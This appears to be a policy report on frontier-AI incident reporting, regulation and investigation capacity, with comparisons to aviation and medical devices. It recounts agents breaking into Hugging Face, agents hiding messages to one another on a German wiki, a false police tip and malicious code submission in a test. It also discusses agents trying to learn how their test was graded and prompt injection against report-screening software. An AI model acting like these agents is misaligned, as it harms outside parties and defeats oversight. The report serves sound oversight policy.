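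State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill of his that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. Still, an auditor who read the security team's records in early July might have asked about the alert of 27 June, though a yearly audit would have been unlikely to fall in that week.

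On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not what OpenAI's staff found on 5 July, because the agents had taken over OpenAI's own service. The state would still have heard nothing until another company was a victim.

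### Unreleased models in Europe

The EU's rules have a different gap. Küsters argues that they probably don't cover the incident, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. The most demanding tests of dangerous skills usually take place before release, so the exemption covers some of the riskiest work a developer does. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

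The argument is strong for the unreleased research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, although the test version had fewer safeguards. A regulator could argue that a model is still on the market when its developer tests it again. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that some people close to the matter also think the incident could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has since questioned both companies, and as of 6 December it had not decided whether to open formal proceedings.

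### The German wiki

OpenAI had another incident that spring, and this time it did not disclose it. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, and used it to leave messages for one another. The site lets anyone edit its pages, and the agents made more than 15,000 edits.

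Two outsiders discovered this in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader who had moved into AI research. They linked the agents to OpenAI through account names, server logs and repeated visits to the site by the company's employees.

A volunteer moderator had noticed the agents' messages months earlier. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May, and the moderator started deleting their messages as spam on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June and stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in July. The moderator had no reason to suspect that a leading AI company was involved, and there was no obvious office to report the messages to.

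It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the activity. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers inferred from this that employees had found the agents and shut them down, which would mean that some staff knew in June. Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before the story and kept it quiet. Four people also said that some at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen its investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation.

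OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases and promised to publish its own framework. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to ask whether the company knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan it refused to answer. The lack of a standard is a fair reason for not reporting an incident unprompted when nothing was stolen and nobody was hurt, but it does not explain why the company would refuse to answer when asked.

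On 7 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". If OpenAI's staff recognised the problem on 22 June, even the longest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice, 15 days, would have run out on 7 July. If they recognised it in late August, a report in early September could have been on time. OpenAI might also have filed only after Reuters published its story.

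Those deadlines apply only if the episode was a serious incident. The Next Web doubts that it was, because the AI Act defines serious incidents by their consequences and nobody has shown any measurable harm. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that was on the market, since neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, without accepting that it had to.

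Some American politicians saw the filing as proof that legal duties work. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The comparison is suggestive but would be more convincing if the Commission released the filing date. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating, although The Next Web noted that the Commission had not announced any enforcement step.

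The agents were probably active on other sites besides the wiki. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a class wiki for high school chemistry, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and much of the work had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually could not tell which company was running them. If a regulator knew which developer to ask and had access to its logs, it could quickly confirm whether that company was responsible.

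### How three outsiders investigated

Outsiders did get access to a developer's logs after the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Greenblatt took part as a METR contractor. The three reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

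OpenAI limited the researchers to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the agents' first contacts with one another in May and a later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and why. OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The researchers were not to judge the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

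The researchers' evidence improved over the visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which are detailed records of what an agent did and thought. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers complained about the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set on the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

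To check whether the new set of transcripts was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for each one in the transcripts. They estimated that the set included transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the messages, but contained only a bit over 90 percent of the messages themselves, because some transcripts had missing parts. Any auditor could use this check when a developer chooses which records to hand over.

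The transcripts were far too long to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only a million tokens long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or 1,625 forty-hour weeks. The hypothetical regulator's 40 technical staff have 1,760 staff-weeks a year, so the reading would have taken them nearly a full year.

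The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were reading about. One summarised a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

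GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. They expect that a careful person with enough time would have made far fewer mistakes than the model did. A second check by another company's model might have helped, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its records to a competitor.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These terms were better than those of an earlier job for the company, when METR (2025) reviewed safety experiments on an open-weight model and needed OpenAI's approval to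 publish its account.

METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits. It used the credits for this investigation and could not use them as income, so they create a weaker conflict of interest than a payment would have. METR's reliance on future access is a bigger conflict of interest than the credits.

### What the investigation was worth

The researchers found details that OpenAI had not made public. About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the answers to their test and mainly wanted to learn how it was graded. The usual explanation had been that they wanted to steal the answers. Developers need to know the actual motive, because hiding the answers better would not have removed it.

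An automated search of all the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. A developer therefore can't count on some of its agents to report the others, at least with models like these.

Critics objected more to the terms than to these findings. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, and compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry that begins after the wreckage is gone. The comparison is partly right, because the researchers could not run the main model. OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own staff, which was a sensible precaution but prevented experiments on how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. However, OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage and says it preserved the data from the service it shut down on 5 July,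 so an authority with legal powers could still examine both.

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, objected to METR's dependence on OpenAI for access. Krueger wanted dozens of people with no relationship to the company to investigate, with as much time as they needed.

METR largely agrees about the incentive. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing all this, but readers can't tell which sentences were softened.

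The six-day investigation was only a first step by METR's own standard. In July, METR had called for investigations that also trace the root cause of misbehaviour and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, those could take weeks or months, while narrower ones can establish basic facts quickly. The result was very good for the time it took, and it would probably not exist if METR had insisted on better terms.

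The investigation's choice of questions is harder to defend. "There's an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it," Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local. The researchers had agreed not to investigate this, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. Nobody independent has asked the staff on duty on 27 June why they let the test continue, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff did, although it has an outside account of the agents' behaviour.

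### A false police tip and a government test

In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little damage. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

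Based on the published facts, none of the state laws would have required Anthropic to report the tip to anyone, because it injured nobody and did not deceive Anthropic. The police also needed to hear about it more than a state AI office did, since a detective might have spent those two months following an invented lead. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

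The other case arose in July, when Britain's AISI, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported in October that no harm had resulted.

Government testers run the same risks as developers, because they also have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do. But incident laws make developers responsible for reporting. A developer may not have the records of a test that a government office ran on its own computers, and the office has its own reasons not to disclose an incident. AISI did publish an investigation, and Anthropic published a separate assessment, so each could check the other's account. A law could require any public body that tests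 frontier models to publish an investigation when an incident occurs. The staff who ran the test should not investigate the incident.

### Which part failed

| Case | Detection | Trigger | Deadline | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Failed, since staff saw warnings and let the tests continue | Failed in California, doubtful in the EU | Made no difference | Good for the agents' behaviour, none for the company's decisions |
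| German wiki | Unclear, because OpenAI's staff may have known in June | Doubtful in the EU, none in the US | Unclear without the filing date | Failed, since outsiders saw only the public posts |
| False police tip | Failed for up to two months | None | None applied | Only the company's account |
| AISI's test | No public sign of a long delay | None for a government tester | None applied | Two accounts, from the tester and the developer |

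Legislators have argued at length over whether developers should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. It is not clear that the shorter deadline would have changed what officials learned in any of these cases. OpenAI went public one day after it understood the Hugging Face break-in, and in the other cases either no deadline applied or it is unknown whether one did. The delays came earlier, before staff recognised what they were seeing.

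A better trigger is also hard to write. A duty to report agents that enter an outside system without permission would cover the Hugging Face incident but perhaps none of the other three, because anyone may edit an open wiki, send the police a tip or offer code to a public software project. A rule that covered all four would have to apply whenever an agent acts on someone else's system in a way that its operator did not authorise. That rule would be easy to understand, but with millions of agents at work it could produce thousands of reports a month.

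## Turning reports into knowledge without swamping the staff

Thousands of incident reports are useful only if someone has time to read them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw the recall of 3,934 medical devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and its officials said a staff shortage limited their oversight, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. FDA staff often could not read manufacturers' status reports or track how many patients the companies had notified (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA lacks capacity to manage device recalls*).

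### Six steps after a report arrives

Suppose a developer reports that one of its coding agents found an old password in a file and used it to reach the internet. Learning anything from this report takes up to six steps.

1. Sorting. An analyst checks whether the danger is continuing and whether anyone needs a warning today. The analyst could work for the regulator, another public body or a contractor.
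2. Follow-up questions. Someone asks where the password came from, whether it still works and when the developer plans to restart the agent. Anyone can ask, but only an office with legal powers can insist on an answer.
3. Grouping. The analyst looks for similar events. If agents at two other companies found passwords in the same kind of file, the fault may lie in software that all three use. A developer that sees only its own incidents can't discover this, but a research body with access to everyone's reports could.
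4. Investigation. Engineers read the agent's logs and interview the staff who ran it. They could come from the regulator, a separate investigation board or an external auditor. Arnold and Llerena think auditors would be well placed to gather the facts.
5. Warning others. The regulator tells the software's maker and other users how to remove the passwords. It has to decide how much detail to give, because a warning can also teach attackers.
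6. Changing the rules. If the problem keeps coming back, the regulator or the legislature can require developers to search for stored passwords before each test.

Most reports would stop after the first or second step.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a similar process in which officials can also consult experts elsewhere in government and request new tests of the model. They suggest that reports about hacking might go to a cybersecurity agency and reports about biology to a biosecurity agency. This would spread the work among people who understand it, but somebody would still have to notice when both agencies had received reports about the same model.

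They would also share information about risks with other developers, but only those that contribute information themselves. This condition gives companies a reason to take part and seems fair for detailed advice on safeguards. But it is a bad rule for urgent warnings, because the developer that shares least may also have the weakest safeguards.

### How aviation divides the work

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

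The FAA responded by asking NASA to run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA researches aviation but does not license pilots or punish airlines. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with FAA funding, and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else who sees a hazard. It now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it opened.

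Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports about the same event and sometimes telephone the sender. They keep a basic classification of every report but analyse only some in detail for a public database. They also remove anything that could identify the sender and eventually destroy the original.

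When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it, but can't order that organisation to act. In 2023, for example, NASA passed on a problem with the charts for a navigation beacon. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed aircraft circling in different directions, and arranged to correct them. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

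The system is cheap to run. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the government's budget office, puts the cost of processing about 126,000 aviation reports a year at about $3 million, or $24 each. Airlines forward 85 percent of these electronically from their own reporting schemes. AI developers could also forward reports, since California already requires large developers to run anonymous internal channels. A law could require them to send those reports to a neutral body without the employees' names, though it would need a way to check that managers did not leave out embarrassing ones.

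Accidents go to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It had 416 employees in September 2025 and has an annual budget of about $145 million, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, mostly in aviation, and helps with about 450 foreign ones. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate or take enforcement action. In 1974 Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation and authorised it to assess how well government agencies handle transport safety, so it can criticise the FAA as well as airlines.

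The NTSB gets more work done by borrowing experts from the companies involved. As the NTSB's *The Party System* explains, an aircraft maker may send engineers, but not lawyers, to help establish the facts, and the engineers report to the NTSB. The company can check the factual report for errors and submit its own view of the cause for the public record, but it takes no part in the analysis or in writing the final report.

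After the Hugging Face break-in, these roles were reversed, and OpenAI set the terms for the outside researchers. A law could give an AI investigation board the NTSB's position. OpenAI's engineers would still explain their systems, because they know them best, but the board would set the questions.

### Why pilots report

Pilots often report their own mistakes because reporting can protect them. If a pilot files a report within ten days of breaking a rule, the FAA may still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* lists the other conditions: the violation must have been accidental, it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

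The FAA also promises not to use the report itself in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes (NASA, 2021). Suppose a pilot drifts from the assigned altitude. If nobody else noticed, filing a report won't expose the pilot. If a controller did notice, the pilot can avoid a penalty by showing the dated slip that NASA returns as proof of filing. The report takes about half an hour to write, so it is worth sending in either case.

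This protection doesn't cover every event. If someone reports an excluded one, NASA forwards the report to the relevant authorities with the sender's name attached. Pilots therefore can't use the system to escape punishment for flying drunk, and the public has less reason to object to the leniency.

### What AI lacks

AI engineers have no government licence to lose, so protecting one would not encourage them to report. The company has the duty to report, and the fine it faces in the US states is already small. A regulator could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the developer, which might matter more because of the risk of lawsuits. But it could not simply copy the FAA's requirement of a clean record for five years, because a developer that runs millions of agent sessions would probably lose its protection in the first year and then have less reason to report.

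Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, many of whom fly the same types of aircraft on the same routes. An analyst can remove a name and a flight number and still leave a useful account. With so few leading AI developers, readers could often guess the company, and people inside it could guess which engineer had reported the problem.

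Patterns are also easier to recognise when there are many similar operators. If thirty crews misread the same chart, the chart is probably confusing. But three agent escapes at three developers may involve different models, instructions and test environments, and each company may have replaced its model before anyone compares the cases. Shared software is an exception, since a flaw in a common tool can affect every developer that uses it.

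Accident investigators also have a settled method. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* sets out the same general sequence for every case, from the first notification to campaigning for the recommendations, and the NTSB has laboratories for examining flight recorders and materials. Nobody has agreed what an AI developer must record, how long it must keep the records or how investigators should establish why an agent acted as it did. The researchers at OpenAI had to work out their own way to check whether their set of transcripts was complete.

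Unlike plane crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun the same situation hundreds of times, changing one instruction at a time, if the developer has kept the model and its test environment. A rule that developers preserve both after a serious incident could therefore help more than a longer incident form.

In 2022, the United States created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a body similar to the NTSB but for computer security. In 2024, the board published a thorough investigation of a break-in at Microsoft. But it had no power to demand documents and existed only under an executive order. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were still investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. A board for AI would need to be established by statute to outlast a change of administration.

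### How much goes unreported

Even professionals who believe in reporting often don't do it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 studies of health workers and medical devices. About 94 percent of the workers agreed that reporting harmful events makes patients safer. About 45 percent had come across such an event, but only 17 percent had reported one. Around 42 percent did not know that their country had a monitoring programme.

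Nearly all the studies come from hospitals in India, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also count people rather than events. A nurse who reported one faulty pump and ignored ten others would count as someone who reports, so the share of unreported events could be higher than the survey suggests.

In the survey of American doctors for *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 68 percent said they might not report because they didn't know how, and the same share said they might not have time. More than half said they might not know that they should. A regulator can address all three problems with a short form and some publicity. People who come across a stray AI agent probably know even less about where to report it, as the moderator of the German wiki found.

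Manufacturers have a stricter duty than doctors, and many still report late. US law gives them 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. A study of 4.4 million manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022 found that 71 percent arrived on time and 13.6 percent late, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Most of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Almost one in six of all the reports studied had a missing or invalid date, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

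Three of the 3,028 manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. A regulator that noticed this could have concentrated on those three. The study can't show how many events manufacturers never reported, and it relies on dates the manufacturers supplied.

An AI regulator should expect some incidents to go unreported. It could estimate how many by comparing developers' reports with what auditors find in the developers' logs. If an auditor reads a random sample of records and finds eight reportable events, of which the developer had reported six, the developer is probably failing to report about a quarter of such events. An estimate from so few events would be rough, but better than assuming that no reports means no incidents.

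### Whistleblowers

Some reports come from people the developer doesn't control. Employees are the best placed to report, because they can know about incidents that left no trace outside the company. The people who told Reuters about the wiki incident might have told a regulator sooner if they had trusted one to protect them.

The EU AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with inside knowledge can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer the office's follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general law on whistleblowers has also protected these whistleblowers from retaliation. National courts enforce that protection, so it probably offers little to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismisses them.

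California's SB 53 is more useful to that engineer, but only if the engineer's job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. A data-centre technician who saw a serious danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers illegal conduct.

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let any member of the public report an incident. Employees could use that channel, but the bill had no section protecting them if their employer then fired them. The June draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had included a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers".

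| | EU | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Attorney general, federal authorities or the developer's internal channel | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| What employees can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Serious dangers and violations of SB 53 | Critical safety incidents |
| Protection from retaliation | Yes, through national law | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | None in the bill |

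Congress could easily correct this omission by restoring the June section. Whistleblowers will still be rare, because even a protected employee can lose friends and future jobs. Some whistleblowers will also be mistaken, so a regulator should treat their reports as a reason to ask for records, not as proof.

### Researchers, users and victims

Outside researchers find flaws by trying to make models misbehave, but many developers' terms of use restrict this testing. A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a poison may lose the account needed to check the result, or fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

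A voluntary promise leaves the developer to decide who acted in good faith. A law could give that decision to someone else and set clear conditions, such as requiring researchers to test only their own accounts, take no personal data and give the developer time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Some attackers would pretend to be researchers, but these conditions would exclude anyone who broke into other people's systems or sold what they found.

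*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form and a coordinating centre that would pass each flaw on to every developer it might affect. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed. The centre could also combine duplicate reports before they reach the regulator.

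There are far more users than researchers, but users usually know less about what went wrong. Many would report a rude answer or a factual mistake. Their reports are most useful in bulk, for instance when hundreds of people say in the same week that an agent deleted their files.

Companies that AI agents have attacked, such as Hugging Face, can supply much better evidence, including server records. A regulator could let victims upload these records and require each developer to check them against its own within a day or two. Developers would do most of the searching, so it would take the regulator's staff very little time.

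### What public collections can show

Researchers can also study incidents through public databases. The AI Incident Database listed about 1,600 incidents in July 2026. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers news articles about AI incidents and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Both are good for finding examples, such as when an official who has just read about an agent with a stolen password wants to see whether the press has covered anything similar.

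Public incident databases are much less useful for measuring risk. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database covers tangible harm from AI systems already in use and does not track near misses. Near misses inside a company rarely reach the press anyway. The number of reported incidents can also rise because journalists take more interest in AI or people use it more. For example, if reported agent escapes double in a year when agent sessions quadruple, the reported rate per session has halved.

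Aviation has the same difficulty, even with far better data. Every year, altitude errors and aircraft flying too close together make up about 32 percent of the reports that business aviation crews send to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF). But the ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) warns that such data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. NASA does not verify the reports in its public database, according to *ASRS Database Online*.

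The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, shows why nobody should rely on automatic labels. Software classified the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is doubtful for a website where people share AI models. An official who copied the label might conclude that the incident met one of the EU's tests for a serious incident. The OECD marks the classification as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official view.

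### What the reading costs

Suppose the hypothetical regulator, with its 1,760 staff-weeks a year, receives 600 reports from developers and everyone else. Reading each one for the first time takes 0.2 staff-weeks, or one working day. Thirty reports need follow-up questions, each taking two people two weeks. Four lead to full investigations, each taking eight people eight weeks. The second column shows what happens if reports and follow-ups triple, for example because a new law covers near misses.

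| Task | Staff-weeks with 600 reports | Staff-weeks with 1,800 reports |
|---|---|---|
| First reading, at 0.2 staff-weeks each | 120 | 360 |
| Follow-ups, at 4 staff-weeks each | 120 (30 cases) | 360 (90 cases) |
| Investigations, at 64 staff-weeks each | 256 (4 cases) | 256 (4 cases) |
| Total | 496 | 976 |
| Share of the office's time | 28 percent | 55 percent |

The extra reports would take up 480 staff-weeks, or about 11 people's time. The number of investigations would stay at four because most of the new reports would describe less serious events. If investigations tripled as well, the total would rise to 1,488 staff-weeks, or 85 percent of the office's time.

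Even the smaller total holds only if developers don't report every minor failure. If five developers each reported 1,000 a month, the regulator would receive 60,000 reports a year. Reading them would take 12,000 staff-weeks, nearly seven times what the office has. That workload is a practical reason to accept minor failures as quarterly totals. For more serious events, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer could send a simple notice first and a full account later if reporting quickly would interfere with the response. The regulator could then read the full account only when it needed to.

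The example also assumes that a first reading costs much more than it does in aviation. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so one day's work costs about $1,600, more than 60 times what NASA spends on a report. NASA benefits from standard forms, many similar events and fifty years of practice. An AI regulator could reduce the difference with a good form, but its staff would still need longer to understand an unfamiliar kind of failure.

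### Contractors and software

A regulator could pay a contractor to do the first reading of incident reports. NASA uses one to process its reports. The contractor would raise the same concerns about conflicts of interest and secrecy as an auditor, so the regulator would have to vet it about as carefully.

AI could read the reports for much less money than staff. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting systems in 2025, one person recommended using language models to summarise reports. Another warned that any automated processing that could not guarantee anonymity would probably harm safety. People do stop reporting once they think someone can trace a report back to them. A regulator could reduce this risk by removing names from the reports and then running the model on its own computers.

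Another danger is that the software will miss something serious. Suppose that 40 of the 1,800 reports are serious, and the software flags 38 of them along with 176 harmless ones. Staff would then read 214 reports instead of 1,800, which would take about 43 staff-weeks instead of 360. But nobody would read the two serious reports it missed, and these could easily be the most important, since a new kind of failure looks least like the examples its developers used to test it.

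Staff could also read a random tenth of the 1,586 unflagged reports, which would take another 32 staff-weeks. They would have only a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the two missed reports in a given year, but over several years they could estimate how often the program misses such reports. The regulator would still save about 285 staff-weeks a year, enough for four more investigations.

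A report can also mislead the software that reads it. Incident reports often quote what an agent wrote, and that text may contain instructions to other AI systems. A model that followed them might mark the report as harmless. The developer could also choose wording that it knows the regulator's software tends to rank as routine. Checking reports with a second model from another company might not help, because the same instruction could work on both.

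The safest use of AI is therefore to decide which reports people read first and to suggest similar past cases. If staff eventually read all 1,800 reports, the regulator would save little of the 360 staff-weeks, but an urgent report would reach someone the same day. An office that can't read them all should at least have a person read every report of a stolen model, a disabled monitor or an agent inside someone else's system, whatever score the software gives it.

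## What government cannot hand over

A government can pay auditors, contractors and software companies to do much of the work of monitoring frontier AI. But someone has to be answerable if a dangerous model stays in use, or if officials block a safe one by mistake. *Accountability* here means that three conditions hold:

1. An identifiable body makes the decision.
2. It must explain the decision to someone who has the facts to challenge it.
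3. Consequences can follow for that body if it decides badly. For instance, a court might overturn the decision, or a minister might dismiss the official who made it.

Everyone knew that the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and Congress investigated the agency after the crashes. But in 2017 the FAA could not have properly explained its decision, because Boeing's employees had not told it everything they knew about the flight-control software.

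### Eight tasks

| Task | What outsiders can do | What a public body should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Run most of the tests | Deciding how much testing is enough, and some tests of its own |
| Auditing developers | Examine records and controls | Licensing and back-checking the auditors |
| Sorting reports | Read and group them | Deciding which cases to drop |
| Investigating incidents | Analyse logs, interview staff | Choosing the questions and closing the case |
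| Setting standards | Draft and advise | Adopting the standard |
| Compelling access | Say what they need to see | Making and enforcing the demand |
| Blocking a model | Supply evidence, raise the alarm | The decision |
| Punishing a developer | Supply evidence | The decision, subject to the courts |

Testing is the easiest task to hand over, because a test result is evidence and doesn't bind anyone. If a contractor does poor work, the regulator knows who did it, can ask for the test transcripts, and can hire someone else.

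Sorting incident reports is more than clerical work because it includes deciding which ones to ignore. Suppose a contractor marks a report about an escaped AI agent as routine, and two weeks later a similar agent disables a hospital's computers. If no official had approved the contractor's sorting rules or checked a sample of the reports it set aside, nobody at the regulator could explain why the regulator had not acted.

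Outside experts can draft a safety standard, and they often know more than the officials who adopt it. But a standard also determines how much danger the public has to accept, which is a political question. An auditor can measure how often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but government should decide whether once in 10,000 attempts is acceptable, because voters can't remove an auditor who decides badly.

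Private bodies can sometimes punish companies. For example, the board that inspects American audit firms can fine them because Congress gave it that power. A developer could ignore a private auditor's order to withdraw a model unless a law made the order binding. With such a law, the auditor would be using public power and would have to meet the same three conditions as an official.

### The EU's powers since August

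The EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88*.

The Commission can demand information, then evaluate a model, then require changes or a recall. According to its online edition of the law, a demand under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. Before asking for access to a model under Article 92, the AI Office may talk with the developer about its tests and safeguards. Under Article 93, the developer can avoid further measures by offering commitments to reduce the danger, and the Commission may make those commitments legally binding.

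Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get access to a model's weights, the computers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing, so the company can't learn the tests. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

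When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify them, which is probably wise, since a ban could exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It is less clear how much such an order could do about a model the developer uses only internally.

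Fines come with the most protection for the developer. Before it fines a developer under Article 101, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer. The implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply and lets its outside lawyers and technical experts see nearly all of the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

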